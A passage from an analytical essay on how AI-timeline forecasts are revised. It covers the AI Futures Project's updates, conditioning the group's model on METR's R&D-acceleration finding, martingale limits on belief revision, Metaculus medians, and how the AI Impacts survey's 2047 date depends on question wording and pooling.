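| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by 2030 |
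| August 2021 | 2029 | Kokotajlo's later recollection |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | Several statements, mostly about AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | A median for the "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A median for AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The early rows fail the first check. Lifland, who compiled the history, guessed each of the first two medians from a single probability. The drop from 2050 to 2030 within one year also involves two different events, since the 2050 median is for HLMI and the 2030 median is for the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, which could come well before machines do every job. Kokotajlo clearly came to expect AI much sooner, but we can't tell by how many years.

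Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Waiting normally pushes a median later, and with a constant hazard, two years without arrival would have moved his to 2029. Unless he had thought arrival in 2023 or 2024 almost impossible, new evidence must have moved the date earlier by about as much as waiting moved it later.

In the nine months after April 2025, the median moved almost two and a half years, from mid-2028 to December 2030, if a bare year in the history means the middle of that year. If 5% of the April forecast's probability lay in those nine months, then by the halving rule, waiting alone moves the median only to the date when the old forecast reached 52.5%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution held about nine percentage points a year around its median, and at that density the extra 2.5 points move the median by about three months.

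The 5% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If Kokotajlo had put 15% of his probability on those months, his median would have slipped by ten months from waiting alone. Waiting would explain the whole slip only if he had given AGI a 44% chance of arriving by January 2026, which is far too high for someone whose median was mid-2028.

Most of the slip therefore had other causes. In August 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasons were largely the ones above. In November he said that events were running somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the pace was about 65% of the scenario's. By January 2026 the group also had a new forecasting model.

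Forecasters can't always tell whether new evidence or new reasoning changed their forecasts. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, but added that he probably found it convincing because of recent events, such as the slowdown in gains from pretraining. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 that July is a clearer example of changed reasoning, since it came partly from correcting errors in the group's model.

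### How newspapers found a longer delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of a Guardian story, said that he had "rolled back his timeline". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, rather than in 2027, and expected superintelligence in 2034.

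The year in *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), was a mode. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The group kept the story in 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

The later dates came from the group's new model. Its website showed a result based on Lifland's parameters by default, and several newspapers mistook that result for Kokotajlo's view. It also wasn't strictly a median, because the group had run the model once with every parameter set to its median value. That can give a different date from the median of many runs with varying parameters.

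Suppose AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a constant hazard and a median wait of five years. If each wait equals its median, AGI arrives in five years. But the chance that both have happened by then is only one in four, and the median wait for AGI is almost nine years.

| What is compared | Spring 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
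| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | Mid-2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| The scenario's superintelligence against the model's default date | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but the last row makes the move look two to seven times as large as it was. The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The modal year in the scenario's title probably added to the confusion.

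### April and August 2026

Soon after those stories appeared, Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier. The group's 2026 updates use a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Waiting alone would have moved both dates slightly later, so news and reasoning must have moved them earlier by slightly more than the net change.

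The AI Futures Project reported that new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the faster trend in time horizons, and that METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also previously thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years, but now thought that tasks taking one year would be enough.

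Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months if each doubling takes four months. That is more than a third of Kokotajlo's shift. The change was a judgement about what the milestone requires, but Kokotajlo made it because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so it wasn't independent of new evidence.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) mostly changed the forecasting method. Because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, it added two other ways of extrapolating, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20×. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to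 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Since April, Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier and Lifland's about five. Some of this shift may not reflect a change of mind, because the AI Futures Project had only just decided that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, only some of its members had assumed this.

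Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the parameters for each method. The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### Filtering simulated runs

The dates moved much further in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models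 lowers it to 1.4×. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74.) Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the group's, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

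In each run, the model draws a value for each uncertain parameter, such as how quickly AI's judgement about research improves, simulates the future with those values, and records when each milestone arrives. It does this thousands of times, and its probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which that happens.

To condition the model on METR's finding, the group kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7× in November 2026 and discarded the rest. The new probability of arrival by date t is then

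(matching runs with arrival by t) / (all matching runs).

Conditioning on "not yet" works the same way, except that it discards the runs in which the milestone has already arrived. That usually removes a small share of the runs, whereas this filter removed more than 96%.

The group's main milestone was now the Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the runs that matched November's acceleration of 1.7×, the median date for the milestone was February 2027, three months away. The dates moved later when the group also required the acceleration to have been 1.2× in May. Going from 1.2× to 1.7× in six months means that the part above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months. This was slower than the typical growth in the runs that matched November alone, many of which reached the milestone almost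 at once.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs that match 1.7× in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
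| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The group's new date of 2027 for this milestone is a big change from August, when Kokotajlo, who expects it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The February date deserves the least weight, because the filter treats an uncertain measurement as exact. A better method keeps every run and weights it by how likely METR's result would be if that run were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the runs have an acceleration near 1.2×, 26% near 1.4× and 4% near 1.7×. Suppose also that METR's result would be twice as likely if the true acceleration were 1.4× as if it were 1.2×, and four times as likely if it were 1.7×. The three groups' shares then become 51%, 38% and 12%, whereas the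 strict filter gives the last group 100%.

A sharper measurement would bring the two methods closer. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the model, and filtering can only choose among runs that share the model's structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations, which don't depend on the model, better support their case for 2027, although most of them extend trends from a single company's recent history.

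Others draw stronger or weaker conclusions from the same evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a doubling of the pace had obviously been happening. In a later post, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people were overreacting. He also complained that many were only making up for an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of speed-up for months and METR's findings should have been expected.

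### What forecasters can predict about their own revisions

Mowshowitz's complaint appeals to a rule of probability. If a forecaster updates consistently, the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is, equals the probability they hold today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. For any fixed date d,

average of tomorrow's P(arrival by d) = today's P(arrival by d).

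Suppose someone in September thought it 70% likely that METR would find a doubling of the pace. If they would give the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 after that finding, and a 20% chance without it, their September forecast should already have been 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Someone who went from 25% in September to 50% in November was either surprised by METR's result or hadn't done this calculation.

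The rule constrains the average revision, but the direction of a revision is often predictable. If the hazard is a constant 10% a year, the median wait is 6.6 years, so the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by that date. A year later, there is a 10% chance that AI has arrived and the forecast for the same date has risen to 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't and the forecast has fallen to about 44%.

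| After one year | Chance | Probability of arrival by the original median | Change in the median date | Change in the mean date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has arrived | 10% | 100% | About 6 years earlier | 9 years earlier |
| AI has not arrived | 90% | 44% | 1 year later | 1 year later |
| Average | – | 50% | 3 to 4 months later | No change |

The forecaster can be 90% sure that their probability will fall from 50% to 44%, but they can't lower it in advance, because the 10% chance of a jump to 100% exactly balances the likely fall. The possible changes in the mean date balance in the same way, but the median date moves later by a few months a year on average, even counting the cases where AI arrives. In nine years out of ten, it moves later by a full year.

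Until AI arrives, people who follow a forecast will see its probabilities only fall and its predicted dates only move later, unless there is relevant news. This would happen even if the forecaster were perfectly consistent. A fairer test is whether the forecaster's probabilities for fixed dates were well calibrated over many questions, but AGI has provided only one question.

Pruss (2023) retells an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A cable guy will come between 8 am and 4 pm, and is as likely to come before noon as after. There will certainly be a moment after 8 when he hasn't come yet, and the afternoon will then look more likely than the morning. If he hasn't come by 9 am, for instance, the chance that he comes in the afternoon has risen to 57%. But this is no reason, before 8, to bet on the afternoon, because there is a one in eight chance that he comes before 9.

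*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the rule to fears of an AI catastrophe. In its example, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will learn this from a sign at one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% at one mile, because they will probably see no sign. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely can similarly expect to grow more worried for a while, but only by a limited amount.

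Carlsmith also points out that the chance of a probability ever growing by a factor of x can't be more than 1/x, so nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will double. This limit makes some dramatic changes of date look less strange. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of something like top-expert AI by 2040. By January 2026, he gave a 76% chance of such AI by early 2037. That change moved his median by about 40 years, but it raised the probability by a factor of only 2.5, and a consistent forecaster could have given such a rise up to a 39% chance in advance.

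The limit holds only if the first estimate comes from a coherent set of beliefs, and many don't. Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in a 2021 report, more than doubled that soon afterwards, and concluded that the original figure had been too low. In such cases, the essay advises saying "oops" and changing the estimate, rather than keeping the new one low to stay consistent with the old one.

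### Testing for excessive revision

A forecaster whose probabilities swing back and forth is probably doing something wrong. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) measures this by comparing how much someone's beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a consistent forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

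The 10% hazard passes this test. If AI does not arrive, the probability falls from 50% to 44.4%, a movement of 0.003. If it does arrive, the probability rises to 100%, a movement of 0.25. These outcomes have probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the average movement is 0.028. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 and falls to an average of 0.222, also a drop of 0.028.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. People whose beliefs moved too much on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so this seems to be a lasting trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount.

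The test is weak for a single question. Someone who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.69, but their estimate would have to swing by 20 percentage points about 67 times to reach that total. A specific pattern predicted in advance is easier to rule out. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that nobody should assign more than a 0.5% chance to their own probability rising from 20% to 30% and falling back ten times.

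Kokotajlo's dates moved later through 2025 and earlier through 2026, which looks like the kind of reversal the test is meant to detect. Suppose his chance of AGI by some fixed date went from 50% to 30% and then to 60%. The movement would be 0.13 and the fall in uncertainty only 0.01. A gap like that across many unrelated questions would be strong evidence of overreaction, but a single case is unremarkable. Including other people's AGI forecasts adds little evidence, since they all react to the same news about the same event.

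The bigger obstacle is that most public forecasts are medians. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, reported without the spread around them, can never fail such a test, because any series would be likely under some pattern of evidence. Medians are no easier to test, since revisions to them don't have to average zero. Forecasters who want others to check their revisions should publish their probabilities for a few fixed dates, as Greenblatt did.

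### The Metaculus series

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024, it had moved to 2031. It then moved later, and a copy saved by the Longterm Wiki on 26 February 2026 shows April 2033. Another copy from less than three weeks later shows September 2032. The latest figure, from the summer of 2026, is 8 November 2030, which was between four and five years away at the time.

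With a constant hazard, six years without AGI would have moved a median of 2070 to 2076, so the shift left to explain is about 46 years earlier rather than 40. News and reasoning can explain this shift, but part of it may come from people joining or leaving the forecasting site.

The forum post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues that a steady fall like this doesn't mean the forecasters should have seen the trend and jumped to the end of it. If the forecasters in 2020 had known that they would later expect AGI by 2030, they should have expected it immediately, but they didn't know. A median of 50 years with a constant hazard implies about a 13% chance of AGI by November 2030. That chance is now 50%, and by Carlsmith's limit a consistent forecaster could have given such a rise up to about a one in four chance. If the forecasters had put only 5% on AGI by then, the limit would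 be one in ten. The series is therefore mildly surprising for a consistent forecaster, but it doesn't prove that the crowd was ignoring evidence.

The separate question about a "weakly general" system shows how a later median can be mistaken for a loss of confidence. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 in July 2023. By the summer of 2026 the median was September 2027, a slip of 20 months in three years. Under a constant hazard with the same starting median, waiting alone would have moved it by three years, to January 2029, so on that assumption the news had made forecasters expect the system sooner than they otherwise would have. Waiting alone could produce the actual slip if the 2023 forecast had been spread evenly up to the middle of 2028, with nothing after that, but few crowds are that certain of a deadline.

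## Reading a survey median and bringing an old survey up to date

The forecast that people most often quote from AI researchers is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. It comes from the 2023 wave of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still cites this date. The same survey can yield 2040, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on which answers one counts and how one combines them.

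### From three answers to one date

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people the HLMI question. About half of them, chosen at random, said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The others gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats gave three points on each person's cumulative probability curve.

The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gave a smooth curve with a probability for every date. To pool the curves, they averaged their heights at each date:

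F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₁₇₁₄(t)) / 1,714.

The headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50%.

The average forecast in a survey may not match any respondent's view. Suppose that 50 out of 100 respondents are sure AI will arrive in the 2030s and the other 50 are sure it will arrive after 2100. The pooled curve climbs to 50% by the end of 2039 and then stays flat for sixty years. With 51 people in the early group, the median would be just before 2040, and with 49 it would be after 2100.

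The fitted curves can also misstate individual views. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data he examined. In the worst cases, the curve matched two of a person's answers but not the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave a 10% chance that a milestone would take more than 150 years, but the fitted curve gave about 0.02%. The pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, so the poor fits matter mainly to someone studying individual forecasts.

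A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so the pooled forecast gives no probability to the event never happening. Some respondents seem to have wanted to allow for that possibility. When the survey asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000, so at least a few people must have entered enormous numbers.

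The published charts can make the researchers seem to agree more than they did. The narrow band around the pooled curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the middle 70% of answers for HLMI within 20 years ran from 4% to 75%. Few respondents seem to have realised how widely they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 10% answered "a lot" and 44% answered "not much".

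### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two ways of asking produced very different forecasts. Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting or pooling.

| Milestone | When the survey asked for years | When the survey asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20, 90% after 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% after 40 years, 50% after 70, 90% after 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

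People asked to name a year gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked to name a probability reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the wording at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and the wording must have produced most of the difference.

The gap remains after pooling. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in one group and after 34 in the other. Their headline year would have been 2040 using only the first group and 2057 using only the second. They gave both groups equal weight and got 2047.

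The same thing happened with questions about single occupations. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by 2043 at 50%, while about 85% of those who gave years expected the chance to reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate forecasts. Anyone comparing two surveys should therefore check the wording of each question. A poll that asked only for years could give a date for HLMI 17 years earlier than one that asked only for probabilities, even if the respondents were similar.

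### Tasks and occupations

The choice between tasks and occupations moves the date much further. FAOL has come out more than sixty years later than HLMI in all three waves from 2016 to 2023. (For 2023, Adamczewski's rerun, with the same type of curve and the same averaging, gives 2110 instead of 2116.)

Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations without choosing between them. Respondents may not think of an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, so the FAOL answers may include the chance of a disaster. For that to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to have been very pessimistic, putting about 60% on a disruption that prevents automation until 2051, because the pooled chance by that year is 20% for FAOL and a little over 50% for HLMI.

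The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer, with 91 mentions, was computer and mathematical work. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone who has been thinking about "tasks" in general.

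Some respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because in the same survey's pooled forecast, AI had an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. Some respondents may instead have estimated when employers will actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Adoption can lag feasibility by decades, so this misreading and the question order seem the most likely explanations. AI Impacts could test the effect of question order by asking some people about FAOL without the preceding questions.

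The survey contains a few clues about which of the two dates is closer to what researchers believe. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. At that rate, these areas would reach human level after a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But this estimate is for single areas of AI, and the last area to reach human level would take longer than the typical one.

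The HLMI date has a consistency problem too. The pooled forecast in 2023 for AI that solves long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, three years longer than the forecast for machines that beat people at every task. People asked about "every task" probably don't go through the difficult ones, as the question-order explanation of the FAOL gap would also predict, though one could argue that HLMI doesn't require solving a problem that has defeated nearly every mathematician.

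Most readers never see the discrepancy. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and the seventh gave both.

### Combining the answers differently

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pools the answers to both with equal weight. He takes the median of the individual curves at each date, while Grace and colleagues take the mean.

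| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90% of being reached by some early date. The mean is about 28% and the median is 5%. For a much later date, they give 10%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 73% and the median is 95%. A median curve therefore starts lower than a mean curve, ends higher and rises more steeply in between. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted.

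The difference is greatest for FAOL, because the respondents fall into two camps. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give FAOL a very low chance, and a minority give it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, there is one big cluster near zero and another near 100%. The HLMI answers vary widely but never split like this. With two clusters, neither type of average is a good guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The invented example of 50 people in each camp is fairly close to the real FAOL data.

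The 2073 date comes mostly from combining the HLMI and FAOL questions. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps them apart, his method gives median years very similar to the original ones. The choice of median pooling mainly affects the forecast's width. The combined forecast covers 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and nearly eight centuries for FAOL alone. It seems odd that adding a second set of answers that disagrees with the first should make one more certain.

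The plain average can be checked from the first two rows of the table. By 2051, FAOL is at 20% and HLMI is a little over 50%, so their average is at least 35%. By 2110, the average is 65%, midway between 80% and 50%. Median pooling instead gives roughly 20% and 80%. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it because it gives the same answer whether one pools probabilities or years. The mean is better for a reader who wants to update the forecast later, because conditioning it automatically shifts weight towards the respondents who did better, as with the three forecasters earlier.

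Adamczewski did not use the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% in any given year that a single one would determine the result. Capping extreme probabilities prevents this, but then the result depends on the cap. A cap at about 10% and 90% gives a result close to the ordinary mean, but Adamczewski considers it too severe for a survey that explicitly asked for dates with a 10% and a 90% chance.

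He mainly advises against quoting a single year. For a short summary, he suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20%) that full automation will become feasible by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Where there is more room, he would add the range of opinion. The middle half of the individual curves give probabilities between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

Giving two points is clearly better than giving one, and it makes the forecast easier to update. The dates 2048 and 2103 are less convincing because they look more precise than the answers they are based on. The HLMI and FAOL questions also come with different instructions, so it is safer to treat them separately when conditioning on the years that have passed. For HLMI, a two-point summary would be a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

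### Updating the 2023 curve

The pooled HLMI forecast put 10% on arrival by 2027, and nearly all of that probability now lies in the past. Machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the halving rule applies. With 10% gone, the new median is the date when the old curve reaches

(1 + 0.10) / 2 = 55%.

The chance of arrival reaches 55% in about 2052, estimated from how the odds grow over time. The odds are 1 to 4 at 8 years after the survey, even at 24 years and 4 to 1 at 87 years, so each fourfold rise in the odds multiplies the time since the survey by between 3 and 3.6. On the same pattern, the odds reach 11 to 9, which is 55%, after about 29 years. A straight line between the nearest published points, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, gives 2057, which is too late because the curve climbs faster near 2047 than it does later.

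The other rows below use the same method.

| If HLMI has not arrived by | Probability already gone | New median is the old | New median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (the survey) | 0% | 50th percentile | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2027 | 10% | 55th percentile | About 2052 | 25 years |
| 2031 | 20% | 60th percentile | About 2058 | 27 years |
| 2047 | 50% | 75th percentile | About 2090 | 43 years |

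So the first four years without HLMI make the date about five years later. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2027, the chance of it arriving by 2047 falls from 50% to 40/90, or 44%. The wait gets longer in the later rows because the hazard in this forecast is just under 3% a year until 2047 and then averages about 1.5% a year until 2110.

The last row deserves little trust because it depends almost entirely on the tail of the pooled curve, which contains the answers of people who typed in enormous numbers and the long tails of gamma curves fitted to three points. The 2052 figure is more reliable because it depends only on the 10% point and the shape of the curve just after its median. Using the straight line instead changes it by only five years.

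Conditioning gives less weight to respondents who expected HLMI by 2027, whereas a new survey would weight everyone equally again. The new survey's median date can therefore differ from the conditioned one even if respondents have learned only that HLMI hasn't arrived.

Years without FAOL should remove less probability from its forecast than years without HLMI remove from the HLMI forecast, since the pooled FAOL forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037. But even a small loss moves the FAOL median a long way, because the curve is so flat beyond it. Between 50% and 80%, the forecast takes an average of 24 years to gain one percentage point, although it climbs faster near 50%. If 2% of the probability lay before 2027, which is a guess, the new median would be the old 51st percentile, roughly five years later. The HLMI median moves about as far when its forecast loses five times as much probability.

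The years that pass without AI's arrival count from when people answered the survey, not from its publication. Grace and colleagues collected these forecasts in October 2023, posted a preprint in January 2024 and published the journal version in October 2025. The forecasts behind the 2047 date were therefore already two years old when the journal version appeared.

### What researchers said when asked again

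If the 2023 respondents have learned nothing since then except that HLMI hasn't arrived, their date should now be 2052. The later waves of the survey show how much the dates researchers go on to give can differ from one updated this way.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

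The HLMI date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, moving from 2061 to 2060. Grace (2022) first reported the 2022 figure as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later made it 2060. With a constant hazard, six years of waiting would have moved the date from 2061 to 2067. Researchers had therefore become about seven years more optimistic, which offset the six-year wait and moved the date one year earlier.

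The forecast date can stay nearly the same from one survey to the next while the expected wait shrinks. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In a 2023 survey, the median date for an even chance was 2047. The two surveys polled different people and used different definitions, so one can't measure a trend from them. Still, "around 2045" meant a wait of over 30 years in 2013, while 2047 meant a wait of 24 years in 2023.

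Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. The passage of time without HLMI would alone have moved it about a year later, so other causes must account for a shift of about 14 years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two surveys, which very likely contributed.

Changes in who answered don't seem to explain the shift. AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. The shift was also statistically significant among only the people asked to name a year. The people asked for probabilities gave later dates, but even they put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both groups combined in 2022.

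The 13-year shift in the date by which HLMI was given a 50% chance is a moderate change in probability. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2060, and a smooth curve through those points gives about 37% by 2047. The 2023 forecast gave 50% by 2047. A consistent forecaster could easily raise their estimate by 13 percentage points given what had happened in AI that year.

The forecasts for nearer events moved much less. The date with a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2029 to 2027. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, the median date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. A general change of mood would have this effect, because a person can add or remove decades from a distant date without contradicting anything they expect to see soon. A real belief that the last few steps to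 HLMI had become easier would have the same effect, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations from the survey.

The median date for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year. Some of this is probably because the curve is flat, so a modest change in the pooled probability produces a large change in the date. The probability of FAOL by a fixed year would therefore be a better measure of how researchers' views are changing than the median date.

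These comparisons all involve mostly different people each time, and only a panel, which surveys the same people again, can show how individuals revise their forecasts. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. As a group, the 49 who responded had put HLMI at 2062 in 2016 and put it at 2076 in 2019. Their 2016 forecast was close to the overall median of 2061 in the original survey, so they were a fair sample of the original group in at least that respect.

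At a constant hazard, three years without AI's arrival would have moved the panel's median date to 2065. The other eleven years of the shift suggest that the panel had become less optimistic, but with only 49 people the change wasn't statistically significant. Each person accounts for about two percentage points of the pooled curve. If the curve rises by somewhat less than one point a year around its median, about six people lowering their probabilities from near certainty to near zero would be enough to move the date by 14 years.

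The panel and the 2023 survey don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods. The figures are consistent with a field that grew more doubtful between 2016 and 2019, recovered by 2022 and then became much more optimistic after ChatGPT. The panel is, however, evidence against the idea that experts always bring their dates forward when asked again. The 2022 and 2023 surveys show that the field's opinion changed, but not how many individuals changed their minds or by how much. Finding this out would require a large panel, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys every month, provided the institute repeats the same questions.

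AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, with 1,580 respondents. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* suggests by its title that the forecast dates moved earlier again, but not by how much. Conditioning the 2023 forecast on AI not having arrived since would move it later, so this would be the second time that researchers' actual forecasts moved the other way. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers think now would do better to start from the 2024 curve and remove the probability it placed on the two years since than to quote 2047 or 2052. Even that estimate would rest on answers given before the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

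### Who answers

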